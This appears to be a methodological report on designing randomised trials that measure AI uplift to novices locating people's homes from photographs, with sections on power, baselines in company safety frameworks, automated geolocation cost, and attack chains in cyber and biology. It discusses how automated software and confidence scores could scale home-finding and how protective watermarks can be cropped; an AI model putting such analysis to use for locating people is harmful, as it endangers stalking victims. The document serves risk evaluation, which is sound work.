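The left side is the logarithm of the odds, which keeps every predicted chance between 0% and 100%. "AI" is 1 for people who have the AI model and 0 for everyone else, and "Expert" is 1 for experts and 0 for non-experts. The values in the last column reproduce the running example (6%, 15%, 40% and 50%) when u, v and w are zero.

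| Term | In words | Running example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a | How well novices do without AI | −2.75 |
| b | What AI adds for novices | 1.02 |
| c | The experts' lead when nobody has AI | 2.35 |
| d | How much more, or less, AI adds for experts than for novices | −0.61 |
| u | How good this person is compared with others of the same grade | Differs by person |
| v | How easy this photograph is | Differs by photograph |
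| w | How much more, or less, AI helps with this photograph than with others | Differs by photograph |

The last three terms are random effects, so the model treats the people and photographs as samples from larger populations. *Intuitive Logic Revisited* explains the reason with experiments on syllogisms, where researchers want to draw conclusions about syllogisms in general, not just the ones they used. Many researchers treat only the participants as a sample. *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) reports that psychologists seldom account for the sampling of their materials, despite numerous warnings. Zhang and colleagues included random effects for both participants and questions when they compared the written responses of novices with and without AI.

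The interaction term, d, can be negative even when experts gain more percentage points from AI than novices do. In the running example, d is negative because AI multiplies the odds of success by 2.8 for novices and by only 1.5 for experts. Experts nevertheless gain 10 percentage points and novices 9, because multiplying the odds by a given factor changes the success rate more when the rate is near 50%. Researchers should therefore use the fitted model to predict success with and without AI for each person and photograph, average the predictions, and report the uplift in percentage points.

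### How many novices

Suppose that researchers want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the uplift if novices' success really rises from 6% to 15%. They also want a 5% significance level, so that if AI made no difference they would wrongly report one only 5% of the time. If all the answers were independent, the number needed in each group would be

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.06 × 0.94 + 0.15 × 0.85] / (0.15 − 0.06)² ≈ 178

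The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The term in square brackets measures how much the answers vary by chance. The denominator is the square of the uplift, so halving the uplift roughly quadruples the number of answers needed.

To allow for several answers from each person, researchers multiply the required number of answers by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of photographs per person and ρ is the correlation between two answers from the same person. With ten photographs and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9, so each group needs 338 answers, or about 34 people.

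The correlation of 0.1 is a guess. *Human-in-the-Loop Control of Objective Drift in LLM-Assisted Computer Science Education* (2026) uses the same formula and the same value for students in the same class, but nobody seems to have published a figure for geolocation. At a correlation of 0.3, the trial would need 66 people per group. Giving each person more photographs helps only a little, since 20 photographs at a correlation of 0.1 would still need 26 people per group.

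The success rates matter even more. If the photographs are harder than expected and novices locate 2% without AI and 5% with it, the ratio is still 2.5, but the trial needs 111 people per group. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports a similar shortfall in a laboratory trial, where the researchers planned for 18.8% of the control group to complete the main sequence of tasks, but only 6.6% did. They suggest that better estimates may require larger pilots, which are easy to run in geolocation.

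*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter significance level of 0.5% for new claims about AI, which would raise the sample size from 34 to 58 people per group. A stricter level makes sense for claims that AI improves productivity, where false positives are the main worry. In a misuse study, missing a real uplift could be the worse mistake, and a stricter level makes it more likely unless the study adds participants.

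### What ten photographs leave out

The calculation so far assumes that the uplift is nine points on every photograph. It surely differs between streets and interiors, as in the earlier example, and may vary even between pictures that look alike. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) points out that a change that makes no difference to people can make a question much easier or harder for an AI model. A model can also answer differently when it sees the same photograph again, and each participant sees only one of its possible answers. Researchers can't separate this randomness from other noise in the trial, but they can measure it by running the model on each photograph many times.

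With only ten photographs, a trial may therefore find a nine-point difference because it happened to include two or three on which AI helps a great deal. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes an AI model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on all similar questions, which has a wider margin of error. Two models can differ clearly on the first measure but not on the second. Likewise, 34 people per group are enough for a claim about these ten photographs, but not about photographs in general.

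Suppose the uplift averages 9 points across photographs, with a standard deviation of 10 points, so that it lies between −1 and 19 points for about two thirds of them. The table shows the approximate power to detect this average uplift. Each person still gets ten photographs, but when the set is larger than ten, different people get different ones.

| People per group | 10 photographs in the set | 30 photographs | 120 photographs |
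| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 34 | 52% | 68% | 77% |
| 100 | 69% | 93% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 80% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

To reach 80% power, the researchers would need about 1,100 people per group with ten photographs, but only 37 per group with 120. The figure of 1,100 is, if anything, too low, because ten photographs are too few to estimate how much the uplift varies. Recruiting another 30 residents to take pictures is much cheaper than recruiting another 1,000 novices.

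*Internet-based language production research with overt articulation* reports picture-naming experiments in which the researchers planned for 80% power with 36 participants, assuming the effect was the same for every item. When they later let the effect vary between items, 96 participants gave only 60% power on one task and 72% on another. Some of the shortfall may have arisen because the original estimates came from a laboratory and the new experiments were online. The researchers concluded that adding items would help more than adding repetitions for each person.

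Simple formulas become unreliable when so many things vary, so it is better to simulate the trial. For *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), researchers fitted a model with random effects to a pilot with 57 people, used it to generate artificial data for studies with 100 to 500 participants, and counted how often each sample size detected the effects before choosing 300. *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models* describes a quicker method, a web calculator that requires estimates of how much of the variation comes from participants, from items, and from differences in the effect itself. For a geolocation study, these estimates have to come from a pilot. Since a small pilot will estimate them badly, researchers should repeat the calculation with more pessimistic values.

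Anyone repeating the study should use new photographs as well as new people. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* recommends this because reusing the original set would also repeat its quirks.

### Comparing novices with experts

Testing whether AI helps novices more than experts takes far more people, because the researchers are looking for a difference between two differences and all four cells contribute noise. The sum in the square brackets now has four terms and comes to about 0.67. If the researchers want to detect a gap of five percentage points between novice and expert uplift, the denominator is 0.05², which gives about 2,100 answers per cell. With ten photographs per person and the same correlation, that is about **400 people per cell**.

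*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives the rule of thumb that an interaction needs about four times the sample of a main effect. Here the total rises nearly 24-fold, from 68 people to about 1,600, because five points is a smaller effect to detect than nine and the experts' success rates are close to 50%, which makes them noisier. The gap in the running example is only one point, and detecting it would take about 10,000 people per cell.

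Half of the 1,600 participants would have to be investigators, and none of the studies of investigators described earlier included more than 11. The 16 uplift studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees ranged from under 20 participants to nearly 5,000, but only three had more than 1,000. A finding of "no significant difference" between novice and expert uplift is therefore probably weak evidence about whether the two differ.

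For this reason, studies usually test experts only without AI, as a reference level, which requires far fewer experts than comparing groups with and without it. If thirty investigators tried ten photographs each and located 40%, the 95% interval (the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data) would run from about 32% to 48%. That is precise enough for most purposes, because the uplift estimate is less precise. With 34 novices per group, the interval for uplift runs from about 3 to 15 percentage points. AI could then be closing anywhere from 8% to 45% of the gap between novices and experts, even if the experts' success rate were known exactly.

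### Separate groups or a crossover

In a crossover design, each person works both with and without AI. A novice might work on five photographs with AI and five different ones without it, and the researchers would choose at random which five come with AI and which condition comes first. Across all participants, every photograph should appear equally often in both conditions.

A crossover design compares each person with themselves, so differences in general skill mostly cancel out. Under the simple assumptions that gave 34 people per group, a crossover would need about 34 people in total. This reduction depends on the same people doing well in both conditions. If skill with AI were unrelated to skill without it, the total would be 50. With the correlations that Riedl and Weidmann found in their chatbot experiment, it would be around 40 to 45.

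Radiologists have long used crossover studies to test software that marks suspicious spots on scans. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers with three levels of experience read brain scans in two sessions, each time with AI for one set of scans and without it for the other. *A multicenter study of artificial intelligence-aided software for detecting visible clinically significant prostate cancer* gave each of 16 readers 30 of its 480 cases, half with AI and half without, and swapped the halves four weeks later. The FDA's guidance *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) recommends at least four weeks between two readings of the same scans, so that readers don't remember them. It also recommends confidence intervals that account for variation in both readers and cases.

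A geolocation study can't copy the second reading and must use different photographs in each condition, because somebody who has already found a home needs no time to find it again. But new photographs don't prevent carry-over, which is any effect of the earlier condition on performance in the later one. A novice who watches a model identify a region from its roof tiles may look at roof tiles the next day, when working without the model.

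Suppose that novices locate 6% of homes without AI if they start without it, but 9% if they have already used it. If the success rate with AI is 15% in either order, the average without AI is 7.5%, and the measured uplift falls from 9 percentage points to 7.5. Randomising the order doesn't remove this bias, because only people who had AI first can use what they learned from it in the session without it. Waiting four weeks between sessions might not help either, since people remember a useful trick for much longer than a particular scan. Carry-over can also increase the measured uplift, if people who have got used to the model make less effort without it.

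Researchers can check for carry-over by comparing the no-AI results of people who started without AI with those of people who used AI first. In a small study, this check will detect only a large effect. Researchers can also avoid carry-over by analysing only each person's first condition, but this discards half the answers.

Separate groups seem better for novices, who have a lot to learn and are easy to recruit. A crossover is more attractive for experts, who probably have less to learn from one evening with a chatbot. To measure an expert uplift of 10 points, a crossover would need about 70 investigators in total, while separate groups would need about 146, or 73 per group.

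### Dropouts and unfinished searches

Randomisation makes the groups comparable at the start of the trial, and researchers preserve this by analysing all participants in the groups they were assigned to. This means keeping novices in the AI group even if they never open the model, and including any novice who leaves early.

The laboratory trial shows how much the handling of dropouts can matter. Of its 153 participants, 25 left early or missed too many sessions, and the researchers counted them as not having completed the tasks. Among all participants, 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the control group succeeded at growing cells (p = 0.059). Among those who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5% (p = 0.025). The researchers rightly used the first comparison for their main results, because people who stay for eight weeks with AI may differ from those who stay without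 it.

In geolocation, counting dropouts as failures lowers novices' measured success rate only slightly, because nearly all of them would have failed anyway. If a tenth of the novice control group drops out at random, its measured success rate falls from 6% to 5.4%. The same dropout rate among experts would lower theirs from 40% to 36%, so keeping experts until the end is more important.

Analyzing participants by assigned group measures the effect of offering them the model. The effect of using it also matters, because a stalker who has a model will presumably use it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends estimating this effect as a secondary result. Researchers can divide the measured uplift by the share of the AI group that used the model, much as they would correct for contamination, provided that being offered the model doesn't affect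 people who don't use it.

Timing data have a related problem because most searches in the running example never succeed. If a novice is still looking after four hours, we know only that he would have needed longer, so his time is neither four hours nor missing. Leaving out such searches can make the average time higher with AI even though AI helps, as in the earlier invented example.

One solution is to average the time participants take to find the correct answer, counting every search that doesn't succeed within a fixed limit as the full limit. With a four-hour limit, the same invented novices average 228 minutes without AI and 213 with it, so AI saves 15 minutes. The laboratory researchers used this measure, called restricted mean survival time, and found that the AI group succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. They also plotted the share of participants who had succeeded by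 each day as a Kaplan–Meier curve.

The usual version of this method assumes that people who leave early would have done as well as those who stay. That is doubtful for a novice who gives up because he is stuck. A careless analyst could also record a novice who confidently submits the wrong house after 20 minutes as a quick success. Researchers should count both novices as not having found the home within the time limit.

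### Fixing the plan in advance

Researchers can analyse a geolocation trial in many defensible ways. They could use a threshold of 50, 250 or 564 metres, drop a photograph that seems unfair, or exclude people who barely tried. If they choose after seeing the results, they may unintentionally pick the analysis that looks best. To guard against this, they can preregister the trial by filing their plan in a public, dated registry before collecting any data. The plan should name one main outcome and one main comparison, and give the sample size, exclusion rules, model version and statistical model. It can describe the photographs without publishing them.

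The laboratory researchers registered their trial before it began and their detailed analysis plan while it was running. After the study ended, they lowered the amount of virus that counted as success to a fifth of the original requirement, because the materials they had provided made that requirement unrealistic. They did this before learning which participants had used AI, so they couldn't have chosen the new target to favour either group. A geolocation team that discovered, for example, that one photograph had the wrong coordinates could also change its plan before learning who had used AI.

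### "Not significant" and "no uplift"

Suppose a small trial has 12 novices per group, with ten photographs each, and finds success rates of 6% and 15%. The estimated uplift is nine percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −2 to 20. The result is not statistically significant because the interval includes zero, but it would be a serious mistake to treat it as evidence that the model is safe, because the interval also includes an uplift of 20 points. If the true uplift were nine points, a trial of this size would fail to detect it about 60% of the time, even before allowing for differences between photographs.

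The laboratory trial's main result was also not statistically significant, and its interval included the possibility that AI more than doubled the completion rate. *STREAM (ChemBio)* acknowledges that practical limits often force evaluators to use small samples, but warns against overstating the results.

If "not significant" counts as reassurance, companies also have an incentive to run small, noisy studies, because those are the most likely to produce that result.

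### Testing against a tolerable limit

A better approach is to decide before the trial what the largest tolerable uplift would be, and then test whether the data rule out anything larger. Suppose that the limit is five points. The researchers calculate the 95% interval for the uplift and check whether its upper end is below five. (Some use a 90% interval, which allows a 5% chance of wrongly passing a model whose true uplift is exactly at the limit. The 95% interval reduces this to 2.5%.)

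| Uplift and 95% interval, in points | Is there uplift? | Is it below the limit of 5? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 (7 to 17) | Yes | No, it is above |
| 9 (3 to 15) | Yes | Unclear |
| 9 (−2 to 20) | Unclear | Unclear |
| 2.5 (1 to 4) | Yes | Yes |
| 1 (−2 to 4) | Unclear | Yes |

A significance test alone would make the third result look more reassuring than the fourth, because only the fourth is statistically significant. Yet the fourth is tolerable, and the third might be far above the limit.

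Under this test, a small study will usually fail to show that a model is safe, which rightly puts the burden of proof on those who claim it is. But proving that uplift is low can take a very large and expensive study. These are the sample sizes needed for an 80% chance of ruling out an uplift of five percentage points or more, if novices locate 6% of homes without AI and all the other assumptions are as before.

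| True uplift | People per group |
| --- | --- |
| 0 points | 68 |
| 2 points | About 215 |
| 4 points | About 2,200 |

Variation between photographs would increase these numbers, so a large set of photographs is just as important here.

The limit has to come from a judgement about harm, not from statistics. Researchers must also set it before they see the data, or they will be tempted to put it just above the upper end of the estimated range. In the laboratory trial, an additional analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, and suggested that a ratio above 2.62 was improbable. The researchers planned this analysis only after they had seen how few people completed the tasks. They also note that there is no consensus on how much uplift for novices is meaningful, so readers may disagree about whether the upper figure is reassuring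 or alarming.

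## From measured uplift to marginal risk

To set a tolerable limit on uplift, researchers need to know how much harm a percentage point would do. Nine points could mean thousands of additional homes found each year or hardly any, depending on how many people try. Kapoor and colleagues proposed a six-step framework for turning a concern about misuse into an estimate of added risk. They designed it for models that anyone can download, but the steps work equally well for a chatbot. When they used it to assess seven published studies of misuse, they found the risk analysis incomplete in six. They point out that those six studies are insufficient as evidence of added risk, but not necessarily wrong.

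### The six steps, applied to geolocation

The analysis starts by defining the threat, including who the attacker is, what resources they have and how they would use the model. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically. In the running example, the attacker is the acquaintance, who has one photograph, the name of the city and one evening.

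Researchers then estimate the existing risk, which is the harm this person would do without the model. Novices with ordinary tools locate 6% of the homes. But an acquaintance might also find a home without a photograph, by asking a mutual friend or following the victim from work, and a geolocation trial doesn't measure this.

Some defences already exist. Most social media platforms remove metadata from photos, some chatbots refuse to locate homes, GeoSpy is closed to the public, and the police can arrest stalkers. Removing metadata doesn't help much against a model that can work out the location from the picture itself.

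The uplift trial provides part of the evidence for the fourth step, the added risk. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged that downloadable models added little risk to the automated search for software vulnerabilities, because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the models too. They found considerable added risk from sexual images altered without consent, because the models let non-experts make images of specific people and could run on a phone. Geolocation seems to fall between the two. Free tools already exist, as they do for finding vulnerabilities, but a woman whose address a stalker has found has no equivalent of a software patch.

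The fifth step is to assess how easily people could defend themselves against the new risk. *GEO-Detective* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested four ways of protecting photographs. The most effective was a visible watermark stating that geolocation was not allowed, which led the models to decline to answer. A watermark is easy to add, but a stalker could crop it out or use a model that ignores it. People could also run a model on their own photographs before posting them, and leave out any that it locates.

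Finally, researchers state their assumptions. In a geolocation study, for example, they assume that attackers use the same model as the participants and get no better at using it. The study also covers only one way AI might help. An expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues warned that finding no uplift on one pathway doesn't rule out uplift on the others. A model that is poor at reading photographs might still find the victim's gym by searching years of her posts.

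The framework isn't enough to decide whether to release a model, because it doesn't compare the added risk with the benefits. In geolocation, the benefits include faster work by the journalists and human rights investigators who use the same skill.

### The arithmetic

Added harm is the difference between two products:

added harm = (attempts × chance of success × harm per success, with AI) − (attempts × chance of success × harm per success, without AI)

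It is easiest to count successes first and consider the harm of each later. Suppose that novices make 10,000 attempts a year, each like an attempt in the trial. The table shows how many homes they would find under three sets of invented assumptions.

| Assumptions | Homes found without AI | Homes found with AI | Added by AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All the novices work alone | 600 | 1,500 | 900 |
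| A fifth get expert help, with or without AI | 1,280 | 2,000 | 720 |
| A fifth get expert help, and AI doubles the attempts | 1,280 | 4,000 | 2,720 |

In the second row, 2,000 of the attempts have a 40% chance of success with or without AI, so AI affects only the other 8,000. This assumes that the experts don't use AI. If they did, and located 50% of the homes, AI would add 920 successes instead of 720.

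The third row assumes that a fifth of the new attackers also get expert help. That seems doubtful for people who try only because AI has made it easy. If they all work alone with the model, AI adds 2,220 successes, still three times as many as when the number of attempts stays the same.

A trial measures the chance that an attempt succeeds, but not how many attempts people make. The earlier interval for 34 novices per group, 3 to 15 percentage points, corresponds to 300 to 1,500 additional homes in the first row. The uncertainty about attempts could easily be larger. Nine points of uplift would add 90 successes a year if there were 1,000 attempts, and 9,000 if there were 100,000. In the first row, a 60% increase in attempts would add as many homes as the measured uplift, because 6,000 more attempts with a 15% chance of success also add 900 homes.

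Harm per success is harder to estimate, and some attempts do harm even when they fail. In the earlier example of false identifications, AI led novices to 21 more wrong homes per 100 attempts, or 2,100 per 10,000. If going to a wrong home does a tenth as much harm on average as finding the victim, the wrong homes add as much harm as 210 successes. Researchers should report this weighting, since others may reasonably choose a different one.

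### How many people try

A trial can't measure how many people would try to find someone's home, because its designers set the number of attempts. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how to estimate such a number. The researchers first estimate the risk without language models, using historical rates, case studies and incident reports, and then estimate how much the models add. At least one expert in the field reviews each scenario. To test this review, the researchers falsified three of 12 probabilities, and the reasons given for those three, before sending them all to a cybersecurity expert. A geolocation team could test its reviewers in the same way.

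Police files and surveys of stalking victims are the obvious sources for attempts without AI. The total number of stalking cases would be a poor substitute for the number of attempts, since a former partner may already know the address. The useful records describe how the stalker found the home, as the press reports of the Tokyo case did. Even these mostly cover people who succeeded or whom the police caught, so researchers would have to estimate the number of failed attempts separately.

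Companies that run geolocation services may have better evidence on attempts with AI. GeoSpy received requests for help with stalking while it was public, which shows that at least some people will try when a tool is easy to get. Dividing the number of those requests by the number of users would give a useful starting point. Chatbot companies could also count how often people upload a photograph of a home and ask where it is, but a fact-checker might ask the same question. Kapoor and colleagues describe this difficulty in cybersecurity, where looking for vulnerabilities is not necessarily misuse.

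Police purchases of GeoSpy are weaker evidence. They suggest that professionals think the tool saves them work, but they don't show how many private individuals would misuse a similar one. Records of officers searching for people unconnected to any case would be more relevant.

Researchers could use a staggered release to find out whether AI increases the number of attempts. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that companies often introduce products in phases, which creates something close to an experiment. If a company released a new image feature in some regions before others, researchers could use search engine records and chatbot logs to compare how often people in each region tried to locate homes. The effect on reported stalking would probably be too small to detect.

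### Software that works without a person

The trial also does not measure automated attacks. Each participant works on a few photographs by hand, but an attacker could run software on thousands with no skilled person involved. The attacker might be a burglar looking for expensive living rooms, or someone who wants the address of everyone in a campaign group.

GEO-Detective is a research version of such software. It first scores how difficult a photograph is, adding points for landmarks and readable text and subtracting them for indoor scenes. It then chooses its tools accordingly. It can crop the picture to useful details, run image searches and read the results, and it can try another method if its answer is incomplete. On 1,000 Flickr photographs and the DoxBench set, it did somewhat better than OpenAI's o3 working alone. Zhang, Wu and colleagues argue that such attacks used to be limited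 in scale because they required expertise and manual work. But they scored answers only by country, region and city, so their results don't show how many homes the software could find.

A useful measure for this kind of attack is the cost per correct location, which is the cost of an attempt divided by its chance of success. The next example uses invented figures. A novice's time is worth $15 an hour and an expert's $50, and an attempt by either takes four hours. The software costs 20 cents per photograph and locates only 5% of the homes.

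| Method | Cost per attempt | Chance of success | Cost per correct location |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novice without AI | $60 | 6% | $1,000 |
| Novice with AI | $60 | 15% | $400 |
| Expert without AI | $200 | 40% | $500 |
| Software alone | $0.20 | 5% | $4 |
| Software, with a novice checking each answer for 10 minutes | $2.70 | 5% | $54 |

The software finds homes for less than a hundredth of what it costs a novice without AI. For $2,000, an attacker could run it on 10,000 photographs and get 500 correct addresses, mixed in with 9,500 wrong ones. A contest judged on accuracy alone would make the software look harmless, because it is slightly less accurate than the novice.

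Someone then has to sort the right addresses from the wrong ones, which accounts for most of the $54 in the last row. Kapoor and colleagues note that falling computing costs would affect how far misuse could scale. In this example, halving the cost of the software would reduce the total only from $54 to $52. Reliable confidence scores for the software's answers would help the attacker much more. A burglar who doesn't care which homes he finds could keep only the 100 answers with the highest scores.

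Researchers can measure all this without recruiting anyone, by running the software on the trial's photographs. They should record the cost, how often the software locates a photograph to within 50 metres, how often its most confident answers are right, and how many photographs it processes before the provider blocks the account. The cost per correct location matters less for a stalker who wants only one address and is willing to spend months finding it.

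### The moving baseline

Added risk also depends on what researchers compare the model with. Suppose three models come out over several years, and each helps novices find three more homes in 100 than the one before.

| | Homes located | Gain over the previous model | Gain over ordinary tools |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary tools, no AI | 6% | – | – |
| First model | 9% | 3 points | 3 points |
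| Second model | 12% | 3 points | 6 points |
| Third model | 15% | 3 points | 9 points |

If the largest tolerable uplift is five points, every model passes when researchers compare it with the one before. But together the models add nine points, or 900 more homes for every 10,000 attempts. An expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues called this a "boiling frog" problem, because gradual changes in the baseline can hide a large change in what people can do.

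Small trials make the problem worse. Under the same simple assumptions as before, a trial needs 34 novices per group to detect an increase from 6% to 15%, but about 390 per group to detect an increase from 12% to 15%. With only 34 per group, it would miss the smaller increase nearly nine times out of ten, and three companies in a row could report finding no significant uplift.

There is still a good case for comparing a model with what is available now. The company that makes the third model can't undo the first two. If it cancels the release, novices will still locate 12% of the homes, so its decision affects only three percentage points. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that a downloadable model adds minimal risk if it merely replicates capabilities that are already cheap and accessible. Similarly, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says in its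 *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) that safety frameworks are especially valuable where a model is more than "a similarly effective alternative to existing tools".

But attackers may not use the best model available. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler et al., 2025) examines the argument that a company can weaken its safeguards without increasing misuse if a competitor's equally capable model has weaker ones. The argument holds only if attackers know about the competitor's model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two together. All three conditions are doubtful in geolocation. An acquaintance will probably use the chatbot already on his phone, and a stalker could ask two models and start searching where their answers agree.

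The comparison can also go out of date. A downloadable model that adds no marginal risk today could be the main source of risk next year if companies withdraw the closed models that match it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a "slippery slope" to judge each downloadable model against the developer's previous one.

A fixed reference from before modern AI, such as ordinary tools without AI, avoids these problems. It shows the full nine points, and no company can make its own model look safer by pointing to a careless competitor. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns that without such a reference, each company might behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. Williams and colleagues compare the situation to a worker who spends time in five asbestos mines, when exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's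 owner could argue that he would have become ill anyway, yet some courts would hold all the owners liable.

A fixed reference becomes outdated. Eventually every new model will exceed the limit, including models weaker than those already in wide use, and the result will no longer help anyone decide about a particular release. The old conditions are also hard to recreate. A study can block chatbots and AI summaries, but it can't give participants the search engine or the web of 2021.

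Reporting both comparisons seems clearly better than choosing one. A trial can randomly assign novices to ordinary tools without AI, the best model already available, or the new model. In the example, the three points should inform the decision about this release, and the nine should inform decisions about how much protection people need from all the models together. If a company can afford only a small trial, the comparison with ordinary tools will be more informative because its effect is large enough to detect.

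*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers at least state which kind of baseline they use, and prepare to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. Developers should also report the increase in risk in absolute terms. As *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* points out, 5% more deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than 5% more from shark attacks.

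### The baselines in company safety frameworks

AI companies' safety frameworks don't share a baseline. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses a fixed baseline for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives novices meaningful help to create known threats, "relative to unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company meets new legal requirements, repeats this wording.

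Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has separate thresholds for known and novel weapons. The threshold for novel weapons depends on whether a well-resourced team could use the model to do work that would otherwise require one of a few hundred leading specialists. A footnote explains that "otherwise" means, for example, a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023. The threshold for known weapons doesn't specify a baseline. The table compares these thresholds with three 2025 frameworks that Williams and colleagues quote.

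| Framework | What the company looks for | Compared with |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Meaningful help for novices to create known biological or chemical threats | Tools available in 2021 |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Significant help for people with basic technical backgrounds to make known weapons | No baseline named |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Ability to replace scarce experts in developing novel weapons | The best AI models of 2023 |
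| Amazon, 2025 | Material uplift towards weapons or cyber attacks | Public research and existing tools, such as internet search |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Marginal uplift, as part of a wider assessment | Tools and information available now, including downloadable models |
| Meta, 2025 | A catastrophic scenario that would not occur without the model | The world without this particular model |

Amazon's baseline is ambiguous, because "existing tools" might include other companies' chatbots. Microsoft's baseline changes with every new downloadable model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* criticises Microsoft for making its assessment depend on other companies' tolerance for risk. Meta's wording is the most permissive in the table if Meta takes it literally, because two equally dangerous models could each pass on the grounds that the other exists.

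A company can also use one baseline to decide whether a model is dangerous and another to decide how strongly to safeguard it. OpenAI compares a model's help with weapons to what the tools of 2021 offered, but its framework lets it relax its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly capable model without comparable safeguards. Under the conditions Williams and colleagues quote, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

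Anthropic has moved in a similar direction. Its earlier policy committed it to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever its competitors did. It now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone. It argues that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The concern is reasonable, but it makes an independent measure of total risk more important.

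None of these thresholds would apply to finding someone's home. OpenAI, for example, defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The thresholds also don't quantify "meaningful", "significant" or "material" uplift, so a company has to decide how much uplift is too much and what to compare it with.

Companies also change the wording of their thresholds. Anthropic revised its threshold for novel weapons in May 2026, saying the new version better matched the threat it was worried about. *Silent Revision* (2026) compares successive versions of developers' frameworks and finds some changes that developers did not explain. One threshold for AI that speeds up AI research used to cover a model that "can or has been used" to do so, and now covers only one that "has been used". Anyone who tests a model against a company's threshold should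 therefore quote the exact wording and the date of the version.

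## Applying the design to biology and cyber attacks

AI companies' thresholds concern weapons and large cyber attacks, so a study design that works for photographs is useful to the companies only if enough of it also applies to those threats. That depends largely on four features of the task.

| | Photo geolocation | Cyber attacks | Biological weapons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Can researchers check success? | Yes, by distance | Yes, on practice systems | Only for a harmless substitute |
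| How many steps? | Few | Several to dozens | Many |
| How much hands-on skill? | None | None | A lot, though people disagree about how much |
| May experts lawfully do the real task? | Yes, if the residents agree | Yes, if the system's owner agrees | No |

Cyber attacks are a closer match to geolocation than biology is. The usual test is a capture-the-flag challenge, in which people break into a deliberately vulnerable computer and copy a hidden piece of text. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026), a mostly qualitative study of 41 contestants, notes that these challenges have objective success criteria. They can also be long. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes two practice attacks that the institute built, one with seven steps and the other with 32.

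*Biosafety and biosecurity challenges during the COVID-19 pandemic and beyond* notes that the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention and a United Nations resolution prohibit the use of microorganisms and toxins as weapons. In biology, experts can therefore provide a baseline only on a harmless substitute task, and no one can check the substitute against the real task.

Researchers disagree about how much hands-on skill biological misuse requires. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that laboratory inexperience is a weak barrier to misuse because the simplest route needs only foundational skills. Automation may weaken that barrier further. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, discusses a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn ordinary-language requests into experiments. But people built that laboratory, prepared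 its materials and dealt with some equipment failures, and its developers did not test whether novices could use it for dangerous work.

### Chains of steps

In Sandberg and Nelson's chain model, an attacker with a 50% chance of completing each of five independent steps has a 0.5⁵, or 3.1%, chance of completing them all. If AI raises the chance for each step to 60%, the chance for the whole attack becomes 0.6⁵, or 7.8%. Making each step 1.2 times as likely to work therefore makes the whole attack two and a half times as likely to succeed.

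One very hard step changes the picture. In the next table, the attack has four ordinary steps and one that almost nobody can do.

| | Each ordinary step | Hard step | Whole attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without AI | 50% | 1% | 0.06% |
| AI helps with the ordinary steps | 60% | 1% | 0.13% |
| AI makes the ordinary steps certain | 100% | 1% | 1% |
| AI helps only with the hard step | 50% | 10% | 0.63% |

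The whole attack can never be more likely to succeed than its hardest step, so the average uplift per step can be very misleading. When AI adds ten points to each ordinary step, the average uplift is 8 points, but the whole attack's chance of success rises by only 0.07 points. Adding nine points to the hard step alone raises that chance by 0.56 points, even though the average uplift is only 1.8 points.

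These figures are for one try at each step, but an attacker who can see that a step has failed may try again. With three tries at each of five ordinary steps, the chance of completing them all is 51% without AI and 72% with it, so the uplift is about 20 points instead of 5. Researchers should therefore allow as many tries as the attacker they have in mind would get, which may be only one if the first try sets off an alarm.

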